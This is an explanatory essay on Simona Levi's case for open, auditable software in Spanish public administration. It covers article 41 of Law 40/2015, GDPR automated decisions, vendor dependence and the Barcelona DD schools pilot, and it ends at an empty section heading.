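# Simona Levi on algorithms and automated decisions in Spanish public administration

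## Who is Simona Levi, and how do Spanish public bodies use algorithms?

Simona Levi is a theatre director and digital rights activist in Barcelona who founded Xnet, an organisation that works on digital rights and democracy. She argues that the software public bodies use must be open to inspection and under public control. Spanish authorities use software for tasks ranging from issuing a receipt for an electronic form to estimating whether a prisoner will reoffend. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 on the public sector sets the general rule for cases where no official takes a direct part. Levi's argument is broader than this rule and covers public digital systems in general, including classroom software as well as decisions about individuals.

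### Levi's public work

Levi campaigned on culture and corruption before she turned to public software. Xnet began in 2008 as a group concerned with copyright and free culture, and Levi later helped start 15MpaRato, a citizens' group whose lawsuit helped bring former managers of the bank Bankia to trial. Since 2018 she has co-directed a postgraduate course on technology, politics and rights, according to Xnet's biography *Simona Levi (Founder)* (2015, last revised in December 2025).

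Levi sets out her position at length in two texts. She was lead author of *Proposal for a sovereign and democratic digitalisation of Europe*, a report on who controls Europe's public digital tools, which the EU's Publications Office issued in 2021 at the request of David Sassoli, then President of the European Parliament. In September 2024 she presented the book *Digitalización democrática*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "digital sovereignty for people". She uses "digital sovereignty" to mean direct control by people and institutions over their data, content and digital tools. Punt TIC, a Catalan government site, reported from the launch that the book starts from the observation that societies have been digitalising for half a century, so the open question is whether the process is democratic. Levi's article *Derechos humanos y sociedad digital* opens in almost the same words. Both the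 book and the article are about digitalisation as a whole, and automated decisions are at most a special case of it.

Xnet, Levi's own organisation, lists her as a member of a working group on European digital sovereignty, digital commons and infrastructure at Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation. It says she has also advised the Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, the Catalan Justice Department on its whistleblower law, and the Catalan directorates for digital society and digital administration. The list is good evidence that public bodies have consulted her, but it doesn't show whether they followed her advice.

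Her part in Spain's Charter of Digital Rights is easier to check. The last page of the *Carta de Derechos Digitales* (2021) of the Gobierno de España names the advisory group behind the text: a coordinator, the jurist Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, then five rapporteurs, then twelve further experts, of whom Levi is one. A footnote adds that members do not necessarily share every proposal in it. During the public consultation on the draft, Xnet submitted amendments as a member of that same group, a sign that the draft did not contain everything it wanted. Levi was therefore one adviser among eighteen, and her membership alone does not make any passage hers. (Xnet's work on a separate Catalan charter is older, as Xnet's *Nuestra contribución a la Carta de los Derechos y Deberes Digitales* (2019) records.)

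The caution applies above all to the charter's section on public administration, which is closest to Levi's cause. That section recognises a right to comprehensible reasons, in natural language, for decisions in the digital environment. The wording on source code is weaker, providing only that the law "may" regulate access to it, especially to verify that it does not produce discriminatory results. The charter has no binding force.

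### Algorithms, officials and models

An algorithm is a fixed series of steps that turns given facts into a result. A paper tax form with an instruction to add line 4 to line 7 contains one. Source code is the human-readable text in which a programmer writes such steps, and a competent reader can use it to check how the program behaves. The mathematical methods are rarely secret. Gardini (2024) points out in *El impacto de la inteligencia artificial en la administración local* that researchers publish them and anyone may use them, whereas companies usually protect the finished systems as trade secrets. In practice, a demand to "open the algorithm" is a demand to open one authority's particular system.

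An audit is a systematic check of what a system does. The auditor can read the source code, examine the input data, or compare the results with what the law prescribes. The last method doesn't require the code to be disclosed. An explanation is an account of why the system reached a given result, and an authority can provide one without publishing any code.

In an automated decision, software produces a public body's decision with no official directly involved. With decision support, the software gives an official a score or a recommendation, and the official formally decides. Gardini, a professor of administrative law at Ferrara, thinks the legal guarantees hold with decision support as long as the official gives proper reasons. That condition matters because officials may trust a machine's output too readily. Tahirí Moreno (2024), in *Una panorámica de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*,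 lists this tendency, called automation bias, among the main risks for public administration. An official who signs every recommendation unread contributes little to the decision.

Software can follow rules written by people or patterns learned from past data. A rule-based system applies if-then conditions, such as refusing an application if income is above the limit. People can trace the result back step by step, explain it and correct it. For learned models, Gardini gives the example of a bank that collects data on old loans, marks each as repaid or not, and searches for features that went together with repayment, including unlikely ones such as the customer's travel habits. Each feature is given a weight, and the bank uses these weights to score new applicants. The method assumes that the future will resemble the past, which can count against people from disadvantaged groups.

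Gardini also writes that neither the programmer nor the machine can explain why a self-learning system produces a given output. This is too strong as a general claim, because one can read the weights in a simple scale, as his own loan example shows. But outputs are hard to explain when a model has very many features or uses layered neural networks.

Either kind of software can produce an automated decision or merely support one, so it is not enough to know that an authority "uses AI". Tahirí Moreno stresses that not every automated action involves artificial intelligence, and that scholars of public law do not agree on which systems deserve the name. He traces part of the disagreement to a lack of technical information about the systems that authorities run. Some Spanish examples, from Cerrillo and Velasco (2025) and from Calabuig, Cotino and colleagues (2024), in *Guía práctica ¿Cómo abrir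 los algoritmos públicos?*:

- Automated decision, in its most routine form: an electronic registry issues a receipt for a document, or a program checks the data in an application.
- Decision support: VioGén estimates the risk of a further attack in cases of gender violence from 37 indicators, and RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner in Catalonia will reoffend.
- Rule-based system: BOSCO checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills.
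- Learned model: VeriPol, a police tool, was designed to pick out false robbery reports by combinations that are frequent in them.

These examples are not a representative sample. Calabuig and colleagues warn that many uses are secret or at least discreet, and that the public mostly hears about those an administration wants it to know about. Cerrillo and Velasco found automated action mainly in simple tasks of little legal weight. Counts for the EU as a whole have grown quickly, but they differ. Calabuig and colleagues cite more than 600 uses of AI in the public sector in 2022, up from 240 in 2020. Gardini cites 868 for 2022 and adds that only 2 per cent of systems were used to decide individual cases. Both 2022 counts are now four years old, and neither gives a separate figure for Spain.

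### What the law requires beforehand

According to Gardini, Spain first regulated fully automated administrative action in 2007, with rules that rank among the most advanced in the world. The rules are now in article 41 of Law 40/2015 (BOE, 2015). Its first paragraph defines automated administrative action as any act or action that a public administration carries out entirely by electronic means, as part of an administrative procedure, and without the direct intervention of a public employee.

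On a plain reading, this definition excludes decision support, no matter how closely the official follows the score. It covers more than decisions, because "act or action" includes the registry's receipt as well as the refusal of a benefit. It also applies regardless of the technology used, so the same article covers a ten-line program with one income limit and a learned model with thousands of weights.

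The second paragraph is about responsibility. Before automated action begins, the authority must establish which body or bodies are competent for

- defining the specifications,
- programming and maintenance,
- supervision and quality control, and
- where applicable, auditing the information system and its source code.

It must also indicate which body is responsible when somebody challenges the result. Spanish administrative law therefore mentions source code, but as something for a designated body to audit "where applicable" (*en su caso*). Article 41 does not require the code to be published or shown to the person concerned, and it sets no interval for audits.

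Spain's regional audit offices have since written a method for checking such processes. Cámara de Comptos de Navarra's *Guía de auditoría de determinados procesos automatizados* treats automated action as a legal concept. The action needs a basis in law and results in a valid administrative act with an electronic signature or seal. The guide, also included in ASOCEX's *Guía práctica de fiscalización de los OCEX* (2025), excludes tools whose artificial intelligence is non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. This excludes the least predictable systems but not all learned models, because many always return the same output for the same input once trained.

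Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

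A public benefit will normally come under the exception for decisions that a law authorises, where the protection is weaker than it first looks. The third paragraph of the article, in the copy provided by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, guarantees human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a way to contest the decision, but expressly for the contract and consent cases. Where a law authorises the decision, that law has to supply the safeguards, and an applicant must look there to learn what they are. The Irish Data Protection Commission's summary, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, rightly says only that the safeguards "may" include human intervention.

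The EU is revising the GDPR. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed on a position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations between the EU institutions come next. The current article 22 applies until they produce a new law.

### A benefit with a forgotten exemption

Suppose a regional government pays a heating grant of €600 a year to households with an annual income of up to €15,000. The law makes one exemption, for households that foster a child, which qualify whatever their income. The programmer codes the income limit but forgets the exemption, and no official reviews the results.

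Ten thousand households apply.

| Household | Number | Under the law | By the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up to €15,000 | 6,000 | grant | grant |
| Income above €15,000, fosters a child | 300 | grant | refuse |
| Income above €15,000, no foster child | 3,700 | refuse | refuse |

The program gets 9,700 out of 10,000 cases right, an accuracy of 97 per cent, but all 300 errors fall on the same group of families, and it is wrong about every family in that group. Together, those families lose €180,000 a year. The fault is harder to notice from outside because foster families with low incomes still receive the grant through the income test.

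Take one of the 300, a woman with a foster child and a household income of €18,000. Her letter correctly says that her income is above the €15,000 limit and that she can appeal. A neighbour with the same income and no foster child receives an identical letter, but only the neighbour's refusal is lawful. The program generates its reasons from the conditions it contains, so the letter doesn't mention the condition about foster children that the program lacks.

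If she knows the law, she may well suspect a mistake, but she cannot tell what kind. The code may omit the exemption, another department may never have sent the record of her foster child, or the authority may read the exemption more narrowly than she does. All three would produce the same letter. Tahiri (2025), in *La actuación administrativa algorítmica*, places missing or insufficient reasons for a decision first among the main defects that can affect the validity of algorithmic administrative action.

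Someone who compared the source code with the statute could find the gap in minutes. An auditor without the code could do the same by entering a made-up household with €18,000 and a foster child, but only if the auditor thought of the exemption that the programmer forgot. Under article 41, the authority should have named a body responsible for quality control and a body responsible for appeals, possibly the same one, before it sent the first letter. The woman can appeal, and she may win. An official then corrects her file, but the other 299 families remain without the grant unless somebody asks why the program refused her.

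## Why does Levi want public software to be open to inspection?

The woman in the heating-grant example lost her money because nobody had compared the program with the statute. Levi wants public software that anyone could check in this way. She argues for it in interviews and essays about public digital systems in general, so applying her argument to a refused benefit takes some reconstruction. Its steps are:

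1. Public bodies act through software. (Levi says this about digital services. Extending it to decisions about individuals is a reconstruction.)
2. People can contest only what they can examine. (Reconstructed from a remark of hers on transparency.)
3. Free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share, matters because anyone can analyse what it does. (Stated.)
4. The administration is responsible for choosing free software. (Stated.)
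5. The software behind automated decisions should therefore be free software. (Reconstructed.)

### From transparency to free software

Levi discussed free software and responsibility with the Catalan politician Raül Romeva. Palà (2024) recorded their conversation in *Els governs aspiren a regular internet*, published in the journal *Eines*. Levi said that administrations should use free software, chiefly because people can audit it. So far they have preferred proprietary software, whose owner controls its use and usually keeps the code secret. She called the failure to use and support auditable software a digital policy that destroys freedoms. She also said that algorithms must be transparent, but she was referring to the ones social networks use to recommend content.

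The link between examining and contesting rests on an older interview, *Entrevista a Simona Levi, activista i fundadora d'Xnet* (Fortuny, 2018). In it, Levi asks for "absolute" transparency from institutions and strong privacy for individuals, because people without information can neither decide nor make proposals. She was describing how citizens take part in politics, not how they appeal against a refusal. Taken literally, the reconstructed step is also too strong, since the woman with the foster child could appeal without seeing any code, although she couldn't say where the fault lay.

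The need to audit public software does not explain why it should also be free software. Auditing a program, for example to find out why it refused a grant, requires the right to read it, and perhaps to run it, but not to change or share it. An authority could publish its code under a licence that forbids reuse, or let an audit office read proprietary code in confidence. Levi's reason for the wider freedoms concerns public spending. In La Marea's *Simona Levi*, an interview about her 2024 book, she argued that public investment in digital tools should pay for public code, which companies, communities and users can then improve and even earn money from.

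### Who would do the checking?

In The Urban Activist's *She Took the Web Back at Schools*, which draws on a meeting with her during the Mozilla Festival in 2025, Levi complains that nobody checks whether the companies supplying public bodies do what they say. She argues that open code lets individuals and organisations of any size monitor a system through online repositories, the sites where programmers store code and record changes to it. Somebody still manages each project, while others contribute money or code and citizens act as watchdogs.

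She told Fortuny that people should also be able to amend bills as members of parliament do, and with the same responsibility. Some have the training, and others know a problem because it affects them. In these interviews, she does not say which office would audit systems, how often, or who could stop a faulty one. Article 41 does require an authority to name the responsible bodies, but it does not give outsiders access to the code.

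Levi's idea of digital sovereignty would not be enough by itself either. A foster parent could fully control her own data and still not know which conditions the grant program applies to it.

Xnet's *Who we are* lists its membership of several related coalitions, including Public Money Public Code, Acción por la Justicia Algorítmica and Coalición Pro Acceso. Membership suggests that Xnet shares their general aims, but not that Levi wrote their demands or leads their campaigns.

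Few citizens can read code, so most could not inspect public software themselves. Accent Obert's *Speaking badly of the internet is forbidden at Xnet* (2025) reports Levi saying in a public debate that she doesn't understand mechanics but drives well. She meant that ordinary people can use technology well without knowing how it works. Her comparison also suggests how they could benefit from open software, though she did not draw this conclusion herself. A driver who can't judge the brakes can ask any mechanic to check them, and citizens who can't read code could likewise ask any programmer to check public software if its code is open.

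*La transparencia de los algoritmos desde la normativa sobre transparencia* (Guichot, 2024) strengthens this answer. Guichot, a professor of administrative law in Seville, generally prefers explanation to open code, but he concedes that specialised auditors can understand code that means nothing to most citizens. Spanish transparency law lets anyone request public information, including journalists, researchers and campaign groups with experts to help them. Most of the complaints about algorithms that he lists came from one such group, the Civio foundation, which is separate from Xnet.

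In the heating-grant case, an association of foster families would know about the exemption, and a volunteer programmer could help them check the code for it in an afternoon. But open code doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. Nobody competent may ever read the code of a small town hall's program, or of a system that decides about people who have no association to represent them. Somebody must have a duty to check those systems, which is a reason to keep official audits even where all the code is public.

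### What "open" means for a learned model

With a learned model, the code reveals little without the trained parameters (weights) and the data behind them. Suppose an authority scores benefit claims to choose which ones to inspect. Its program reads two weights from a separate file, multiplies the number of late documents by one and the number of recent changes of address by the other, adds the results, and flags any claim that scores 5 or more.

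Consider a claimant who has sent every document on time and has moved house twice.

| | Weight for late documents | Weight for changes of address | Claimant's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File A | 3 | 0 | 0 | no inspection |
| File B | 1 | 3 | 6 | inspection |

The code is the same in both cases. Someone who read only the code would learn which factors the program uses, but would need the weights to learn whether moving house counts against a claimant. To find out whether people who move really make more mistakes in their claims, or whether inspectors found more of their mistakes by visiting them more often, an auditor would have to examine the past cases.

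Levi told Palà that AI should be open-source and auditable, but she did not specify what has to be open. Open-source AI had no settled definition at the time. Less than two months earlier, Alvy (2024) had reported in *Sobre la definición de «inteligencia artificial de código abierto»* that the Open Source Initiative was consulting the public on the first version of a definition. Levi's argument holds for learned models only if "open" includes the trained parameters and some access to the data.

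Publishing the data would conflict with Levi's own principle of privacy for individuals, because past benefit claims contain incomes, illnesses and family circumstances. One solution, inferred from her two principles rather than proposed by her, would be to publish the code and the weights and let auditors see the records in confidence. However, "anyone" could then no longer carry out the whole check. Even auditors with full access face limits. Levitina (2024) warns in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada* that poor traceability makes errors in such systems hard to find and correct.

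### Her view of AI and regulation

Levi wants AI systems to be open to scrutiny, but she does not oppose their use. She told Palà that she is "totally" in favour of AI. She thinks it could let everyone work less and have more time to learn and take part in public life. In La Marea, she called it insane to demonise a technology and named health and information as fields where AI is useful.

She would also like public offices to make better use of software. In the *Eines* conversation she said that technology should help both those who make political decisions and those who carry them out, and she complained about offices that ask citizens for papers the administration itself has issued. This fits with her 2018 warning to Fortuny that the worst mistake is to treat technology as a cure-all that solves problems with algorithms, because she objects to relying on software in place of people's judgement.

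Levi puts enforcing existing laws before passing new ones. She told Palà that the first question is whether the businesses around AI respect existing laws, and said they do not, because the large technology companies already violate privacy. She also thinks too much regulation can hold back more open tools. Her example is the GDPR, which she considers a good law that institutions have applied badly. Schools must ask families every year for permission to photograph their children, although she reads the law as requiring it only once.

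In the same conversation, she did call for a new prohibition, a ban on using data for profiling, when asked about the business model of the big platforms. If that ban covered public bodies, it could apply to tools such as RisCanvi, the Catalan risk score for prisoners, but it would be unfair to infer a position on prisons from her answer.

Levi prefers to rely on existing law, but she also demands open code, and article 41 does not oblige anyone to publish code. Her two positions are compatible if authorities choose to open their software when they commission or buy it. Guichot cites a provision of Spanish law that allows public bodies to declare applications they own open source where this makes the administration more transparent. Because the provision is optional, an authority that doesn't want scrutiny can decline. If Levi wants openness from unwilling authorities too, she needs a new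 legal obligation.

In November 2026 Levi still saw both risks and potential in AI technologies, and said that "the only answer is more democracy" (Coronado Nadal, 2026, *Simona Levi*). Coronado Nadal's introduction explains this as democratic control, in which more people can watch the tools, access them, benefit from them and decide their limits. Deciding on limits goes further than inspection, because someone who reads a scoring system's code can learn what it does but needs political power to have it withdrawn.

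### Trust in authority, human or machine

In Xnet's *No es la IA* (September 2026), Levi argues that people have learned to trust authority blindly and now extend the habit to machines. She disputes the common complaint that they trust AI too much. She starts from the saying that 90 per cent of everything is rubbish, which she applies to every profession, including her own.

Her examples come from her own life. Several doctors treated two of her common ailments badly, and each time she took three years to find a good one. She writes that most of the lawyers in the Bankia case did poor work, so the activists had to learn and check for themselves. When she injured herself doing sport, she learned what to do from ChatGPT, while the doctor explained nothing. She would choose a good doctor over an AI, and an AI over a bad and arrogant doctor, and would verify what any of them told her. These examples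 are thin evidence about professions, and the 90 per cent figure is a rule of thumb, but her advice to verify doesn't depend on that figure.

Levi writes about doctors, lawyers and politicians, not officials who use software, but it is natural to infer that her point applies to them too. An official who approves a score without examining it treats the program as an authority, and a claimant may then accept the decision because an official signed it. According to Levitina, human involvement counts under EU guidance on the GDPR only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision, so a token signature leaves the decision automated. She adds that reviewers can also err by distrusting a system without good reason or by bringing in their own prejudices.

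In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no evidence that people defer more to algorithms than to human experts. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* reports that the experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and that those in the largest were civil servants. The researchers compared how far people followed an algorithm's prediction and an equivalent one from a human expert when other information gave reason for doubt.

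The experiment with 904 participants did find another bias. People were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert.

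These results fit Levi's claim that the machine is not a special case. They don't show that people trust either source blindly, because people might trust both equally little. They also come from a survey exercise, and an official with a long queue of files has less time to question either source.

### Code or explanation?

A public body could satisfy much of Levi's demand for transparency by explaining its systems without publishing their code. Cerrillo and Velasco point out that people often use "transparency" and "explainability" as synonyms, although the two differ in law. Guichot finds that international, European and Spanish rules all tend to favour explanation. For instance, an EU expert group asked for information on a system's logic and use of data, so that the person affected can understand, assess and possibly contest the result.

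Guichot bases his case on the difference between two kinds of software. When a program only translates fixed legal conditions into code, its decisions are valid if they match the law, which can often be checked from outside. Publishing the code would do little harm but would often be unnecessary. When a model makes predictions and the authority has discretion, outside checks are not enough because there is no single correct result to compare with. But access to the inner workings of such a system may defeat its purpose, for example if it selects people for inspection. The detail of an explanation can vary with the risk, including the security risks that authorities cite against publication. Guichot wants the legislator to set general rules for publicity and control, and he thinks campaigners' use of transparency law for this purpose is disproportionate.

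Huergo, another legal scholar whom Guichot cites, goes further. Huergo sees no sense in demanding more of software that chooses which firm to inspect than of an official, who need not give reasons for that choice. But Huergo overlooks that a fault in the program affects every file in the country, not just the files of one inspector with an odd habit.

Guichot's argument is weakest for rule-based systems, although it looks safest there. The heating-grant program would have passed any outside test that didn't include a foster family with a high income. The authority believed that the program contained the exemption, so an explanation based on that belief could have listed it. Guichot recognises an exception for procedures that decide about many people at once, such as competitions for staff transfers, where one must know how the program works to check whether the results are lawful. He also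 notes that an authority may reject a request for an explanation if it doesn't have one and would need to produce it. Source code, by contrast, already exists, although an auditor must still confirm that the published version is the one in use.

Others have argued for direct access. Gutiérrez David, in *Smart governments and access to source code and algorithms*, reports that Spain's transparency authorities have settled on the view that code and algorithms are public information, whether they apply fixed rules or make predictions. The best reply to Guichot is in early decisions he quotes from one of those authorities, the national Transparency Council. The council reasoned that access to the code is the only effective remedy, both for people who feel harmed and for citizens in general, until independent audits, supervisory bodies or other mechanisms offer equivalent guarantees.

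This reply treats open code as a substitute for institutions that Spain had not yet built, so the argument would weaken as Spain built them. Levi's position depends less on whether those institutions exist, because she wants anyone to be able to check the software, not only an appointed body. According to Guichot, the council dropped the wording from its later decisions after courts had refused access to source code. Guichot wrote this in 2024, before the Supreme Court ruled on BOSCO.

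## What does Levi say goes wrong when public bodies rely on private vendors?

Levi objects that public bodies hand essential services to a few very large suppliers, on terms that leave the public without control. Her usual examples are email, cloud storage and classroom tools, not software that decides about benefits. She doesn't object to private companies working for the state. Private firms built the school software she promotes, and she wants smaller ones to win more public work.

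### Servers, software and contracts

When Palà asked what stands in the way of democratic digitalisation, Levi began with servers. She repeated a saying from free software campaigners that there is no cloud, only somebody else's computer. She wants "sovereign" servers, which the person or administration using them can manage and control.

Nobody seems to know exactly how much European data and content is held in the tools of large non-European companies. In the Catalan journal Revista IDEES, Levi puts the share at 80 to 92 per cent. Xnet's *DD*, a page about its school software, puts it at 80 to 95 per cent. The European Parliament's *MEPs’ proposals to boost European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* reports a committee's estimate that the EU depends on other countries for over 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. That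 is a different quantity, but it also suggests heavy dependence.

Levi objects to proprietary software, which outsiders cannot audit, and separately to remote servers. An authority that runs proprietary software on its own machines keeps the data in public hands, but outsiders still cannot check the program. If it runs free software on Amazon's machines, they can check the program, but the data is no longer in public hands.

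Levi also thinks that public procurement favours large firms. The EU's 2014 directives encourage authorities to divide big contracts into lots that smaller companies can bid for, but she says authorities ignore the directives. Xnet's *Democratic Digitalisation* describes a vicious circle in which makers of auditable software are too small to win large tenders and cannot grow without winning them. Free products avoid competition altogether, because a school that accepts a free email service, for example, holds no tender for rivals to bid on. Levi blames the institutions more than the companies, and told Palà that institutions find it more comfortable to leave things to Google and Microsoft.

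### Do the best countries comply at only 50 per cent?

Levi told Palà that the countries that best respect the 2014 directives comply at about 50 per cent, and that Mediterranean states stay below 30 per cent. She named no source, but the most likely one is EU data that Xnet cites elsewhere. In that data, authorities in many places tender no more than 30 per cent of public contracts in lots, and 50 per cent is the European average rather than the best result.

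Her article in Revista IDEES also cites the European Commission's Single Market Scoreboard for 2021 to show that most member states make less than half of their public purchases from small and medium-sized firms. Levi attributes this to the failure to divide contracts, but the figure alone can't establish the cause.

None of these numbers measures compliance. Under article 46 of Directive 2014/24/EU, an authority may award an undivided contract if it gives its main reasons, unless national law makes division compulsory. Where division is optional, a country that divides 30 contracts out of 100 complies fully if it justifies the other 70, and a country that divides more can still break the rule by giving no reasons for the rest. The figures also cover public contracts of every kind, so they are weak evidence about software. Levi's percentages are best read as a rough sign that many authorities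 seldom divide contracts into lots.

### The 2021 report

Levi's fullest account of these problems is the *Proposal for a Sovereign and Democratic Digitalisation of Europe* (2021). David Sassoli, then President of the European Parliament, commissioned it from her team after they both appeared at an October 2020 meeting on internet access with Ursula von der Leyen, Romano Prodi and Tim Berners-Lee. He planned to present the report in January 2022 but died that month. It is a reflection paper and does not commit the Parliament to anything.

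The report argues that EU strategies neglect the basics of everyday digital life: internet access, creating and storing content, personal communication and browsing. A few large companies provide most of these services, using code that outsiders can't audit. The report also finds that the EU already has rules that would help smaller firms, but doesn't enforce them properly.

It proposes three prototypes, which Levi describes in Revista IDEES:

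- DD (short for "digital democratic"), a suite of free software for schools, would be the start of a public European code for all essential services.
- A decentralised email system would let people write to each other without a central provider, and would still work with existing email.
- Europe would rescue Firefox, the browser of a non-profit foundation. Levi says 88 per cent of its revenue comes from an agreement with its competitor Google over the default search engine.

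The report's main recommendations are that European governments jointly develop free, auditable code for public services that works with other systems, and that they apply the procurement directives so that firms of all sizes can take part. Any company could then offer services based on the shared code. Levi's dossier on the report says the success of DD, a software suite for schools, shows that the proposed solutions are feasible. That claims too much, because DD's success is very little evidence that decentralised email would work.

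The report's table of contents has no heading on algorithms, artificial intelligence or automated decisions. Xnet's summary mentions AI only as one of the large projects that draw attention away from the basic layer. Levi concludes that an institution violates people's rights when it keeps using software nobody can audit, and this is broad enough to include decision systems. But she reached that conclusion by studying everyday tools, and none of the three prototypes would help anyone check or appeal a decision.

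### The pilot in Barcelona's schools

DD is Levi's main practical evidence. In 2019 a group of Barcelona families turned to Xnet because their children's schools, some with pupils as young as four, were going digital using only tools from large technology companies. One school had asked parents to allow Gmail accounts. According to Levi's account in The Urban Activist, Xnet drew up an alternative plan, which the Catalan government rejected. The city then stepped in, but its first tender, in 2020, covered only a third of the necessary development. Because cities have no jurisdiction over education, they had to present the project as a scientific experiment.

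The software was meant to replace the Google and Microsoft suites that schools use for email, storage, documents, online classes and video calls. It combines existing free programs, including Moodle for courses, Nextcloud for files and BigBlueButton for video lessons. Xnet's *Introducing DD* describes the new parts that connect them: a single login, a shared register of pupils and teachers, and a tool for importing courses from Google Classroom. Two companies, IsardVDI and 3iPunt, won the tender. Several departments of Barcelona City Council paid for the work, with support from the Barcelona Education Consortium. Xnet publishes the software under the AGPLv3, a free software licence that requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to share the modified code with its users.

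Barcelona City Council's *Secure and auditable free digital technology in schools* announced a pilot in five schools. Three schools took part in the version Xnet presented in February 2022, and the number later rose to eleven. At the launch, Barcelona City Council's *First prototype education platform in the city to use auditable open-source software* (2022) called DD as easy to use as the most popular platforms. Xnet admitted that some links between programs were still being tested.

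Xnet was preparing a tender for fifty more schools when the funding stopped. Levi told The Urban Activist that a change of government after early elections had halted it. She probably meant the Catalan government, since Catalonia held an early election in 2024 and Barcelona's last municipal election took place on schedule. She had already complained in Revista IDEES that the project had too little money to meet demand or to let other regions test it properly.

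After the Mozilla Festival in 2025, The Urban Activist said the project was at a critical juncture because the schools had to move to the latest version. In September 2026, Xnet still described DD as a pilot in eleven schools and was asking for a European consortium to take up the code. There is no sign that the planned expansion has resumed.

Money may not be the whole explanation. *A la zaga de Google*, by Jacovkis, Parcerisa and Miño-Puigcercós, examines what it calls the rise and decline of DD through the accounts of policymakers, activists, developers, head teachers and teachers. It found no common understanding of what technology is for in education. It also argues that DD imitated commercial platforms, which limited its potential to change teaching, and that the immediacy people expect of platforms clashed with the slower pace of education. This is awkward for Levi, who wants free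 software to compete with the big suites on ease of use, because a small public project that invites comparison with Google will often seem worse, even with a better budget.

The pilot shows that two companies could turn existing free programs into a suite that schools could use, but not that a public body will maintain such a suite after an election. It is even weaker evidence about decision systems, because a teacher notices at once when a video lesson fails, while a family may never find out that a program wrongly refused them.

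Levi's claim that public bodies become dependent on private vendors has better support than her remedy. Jacovkis and Parcerisa (2026), in *Plataformas, datificación y nueva gobernanza de la educación*, studied the use of Google's education suite in Catalan public schools. They asked who owns, provides, regulates and uses the infrastructure, the data and the services, and found that digital sovereignty was only partial and fragmented in all three.

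### When a vendor supplies the decision system

Levi does not apply this criticism to decision systems herself, but an example can show how it might extend to them. Suppose the region in the heating-grant example had bought its program from a company, under a contract that lets it use the program but not read the code. When an auditor asks for the code, the company refuses because it is a trade secret. The auditor can then only test the program from outside, if the contract allows it, and such tests can easily miss the forgotten exemption.

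Even after someone finds the fault, only the company can correct it, and the region has little power to negotiate the price. If switching suppliers would cost €400,000 in data transfer, new procedures and training, for example, the current supplier could charge up to €100,000 a year more than a rival over a four-year contract before the region would save money by leaving.

The region and the company may also disagree about who made the mistake. The region is at fault if its specification left out the exemption, and the company is at fault if the specification included it but a programmer overlooked it. Finding out requires both the specification and the code. The woman who lost her grant doesn't have to wait for the answer, because article 41 requires the authority to name the body responsible for challenges, whoever wrote the program. But that article does not cover decision support, where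 an official can blame the score and the company can reply that the official made the decision.

In *Cuando el Estado subcontrata la inteligencia* (2026), Enrique Dans, a professor of innovation at IE University in Spain, discusses outsourced systems for grants, benefits, inspections and fraud detection. He argues that suppliers optimise for the tender's requirements, such as low cost, speed or less fraud. If people are harmed, responsibility is spread between the system, the contract and the official until nobody clearly bears it. He also thinks a general description of a model is not enough, because people must be able to check which variables count, how the model is calibrated and which errors the authority accepts.

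Levi's best point is that whoever sets the threshold for flagging a claim makes the decision. For example, if 100 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, a system with a high threshold might flag 60 of the frauds and 200 honest claimants, while a lower threshold might flag 90 frauds and 1,000 honest claimants. A tender that rewards only the number of frauds caught favours the lower threshold, which puts 800 more honest people under suspicion even though no official openly chose to do so.

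Dans takes his examples of serious harm from abroad, citing the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and an unemployment system in Michigan that wrongly flagged tens of thousands of people. He says Spain has the same mix of automation, suppliers and opacity, but he names no Spanish system in which a vendor's secrecy caused an injustice. Vendors are also not the only source of secrecy, since the Spanish state developed BOSCO itself and still kept the code secret.

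### Could a contract secure the same checks?

One reply to Levi is that many public bodies lack the staff to build and maintain their own systems. *The Missing Level*, a February 2026 talk based on work in OS2, a Danish community of public bodies, describes institutions so busy keeping existing systems running that open source becomes optional. Many of them assume that open source demands more competence. The speaker blames higher levels of government for passing down risk without power, not the quality of the software.

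Under Levi's model, officials can leave the coding to companies, as happened with DD, but someone must be able to specify the work, judge the result and pay for maintenance every year. A free licence removes the licence fee but not the cost of servers, training and support, and DD's schools were promised personal technical help around the clock. According to Accent Obert, Levi said in a 2025 debate that better and cheaper alternatives already exist. That may be true of particular tools, but its report gives no costs, and her own project ran short of money.

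Another reply is that an authority can secure many of the same checks by contract and leave ownership with the supplier. For a decision system, useful terms would include:

- access to the code, and to the weights of a learned model, for the authority and independent auditors
- a test version in which auditors can enter invented cases
- notice of every change that could alter results
- export of the data in a format that a competitor can use
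- a fixed procedure and deadline for correcting errors, with a rule on who pays

In Revista IDEES, Levi complains that public contracts lack clauses to protect digital rights and guarantee that products can be audited. She also told Palà that authorities wouldn't leave school canteens to McDonald's, so they must answer for choosing proprietary code for an essential service. Her comparison supports contracts that allow audits as well as public code, since a school can hire a caterer as long as inspectors may enter the kitchen.

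Contracts work less well when a small town hall faces a very large supplier. Open Future's *Public Procurement as a Strategic Lever for Digital Sovereignty* therefore proposes that authorities pool their expertise, share model clauses and give central purchasing bodies a larger role. It describes the coming revision of the EU's procurement directives as a chance to make these reforms binding. Social Europe's *Europe's €2 Trillion Lever* (2026) likewise treats tender conditions as a way to protect rights, and notes that public purchasing accounts for more than 14 per cent of the EU's economic output.

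Even a good contract gives only the people it names access to the code. The association of foster families would have to persuade the authority or its auditor to look, whereas under Levi's model its own programmer could read the code. Tender conditions also don't apply to products that a public body accepts for free without a tender.

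## Do Spanish cases and law support her demands?

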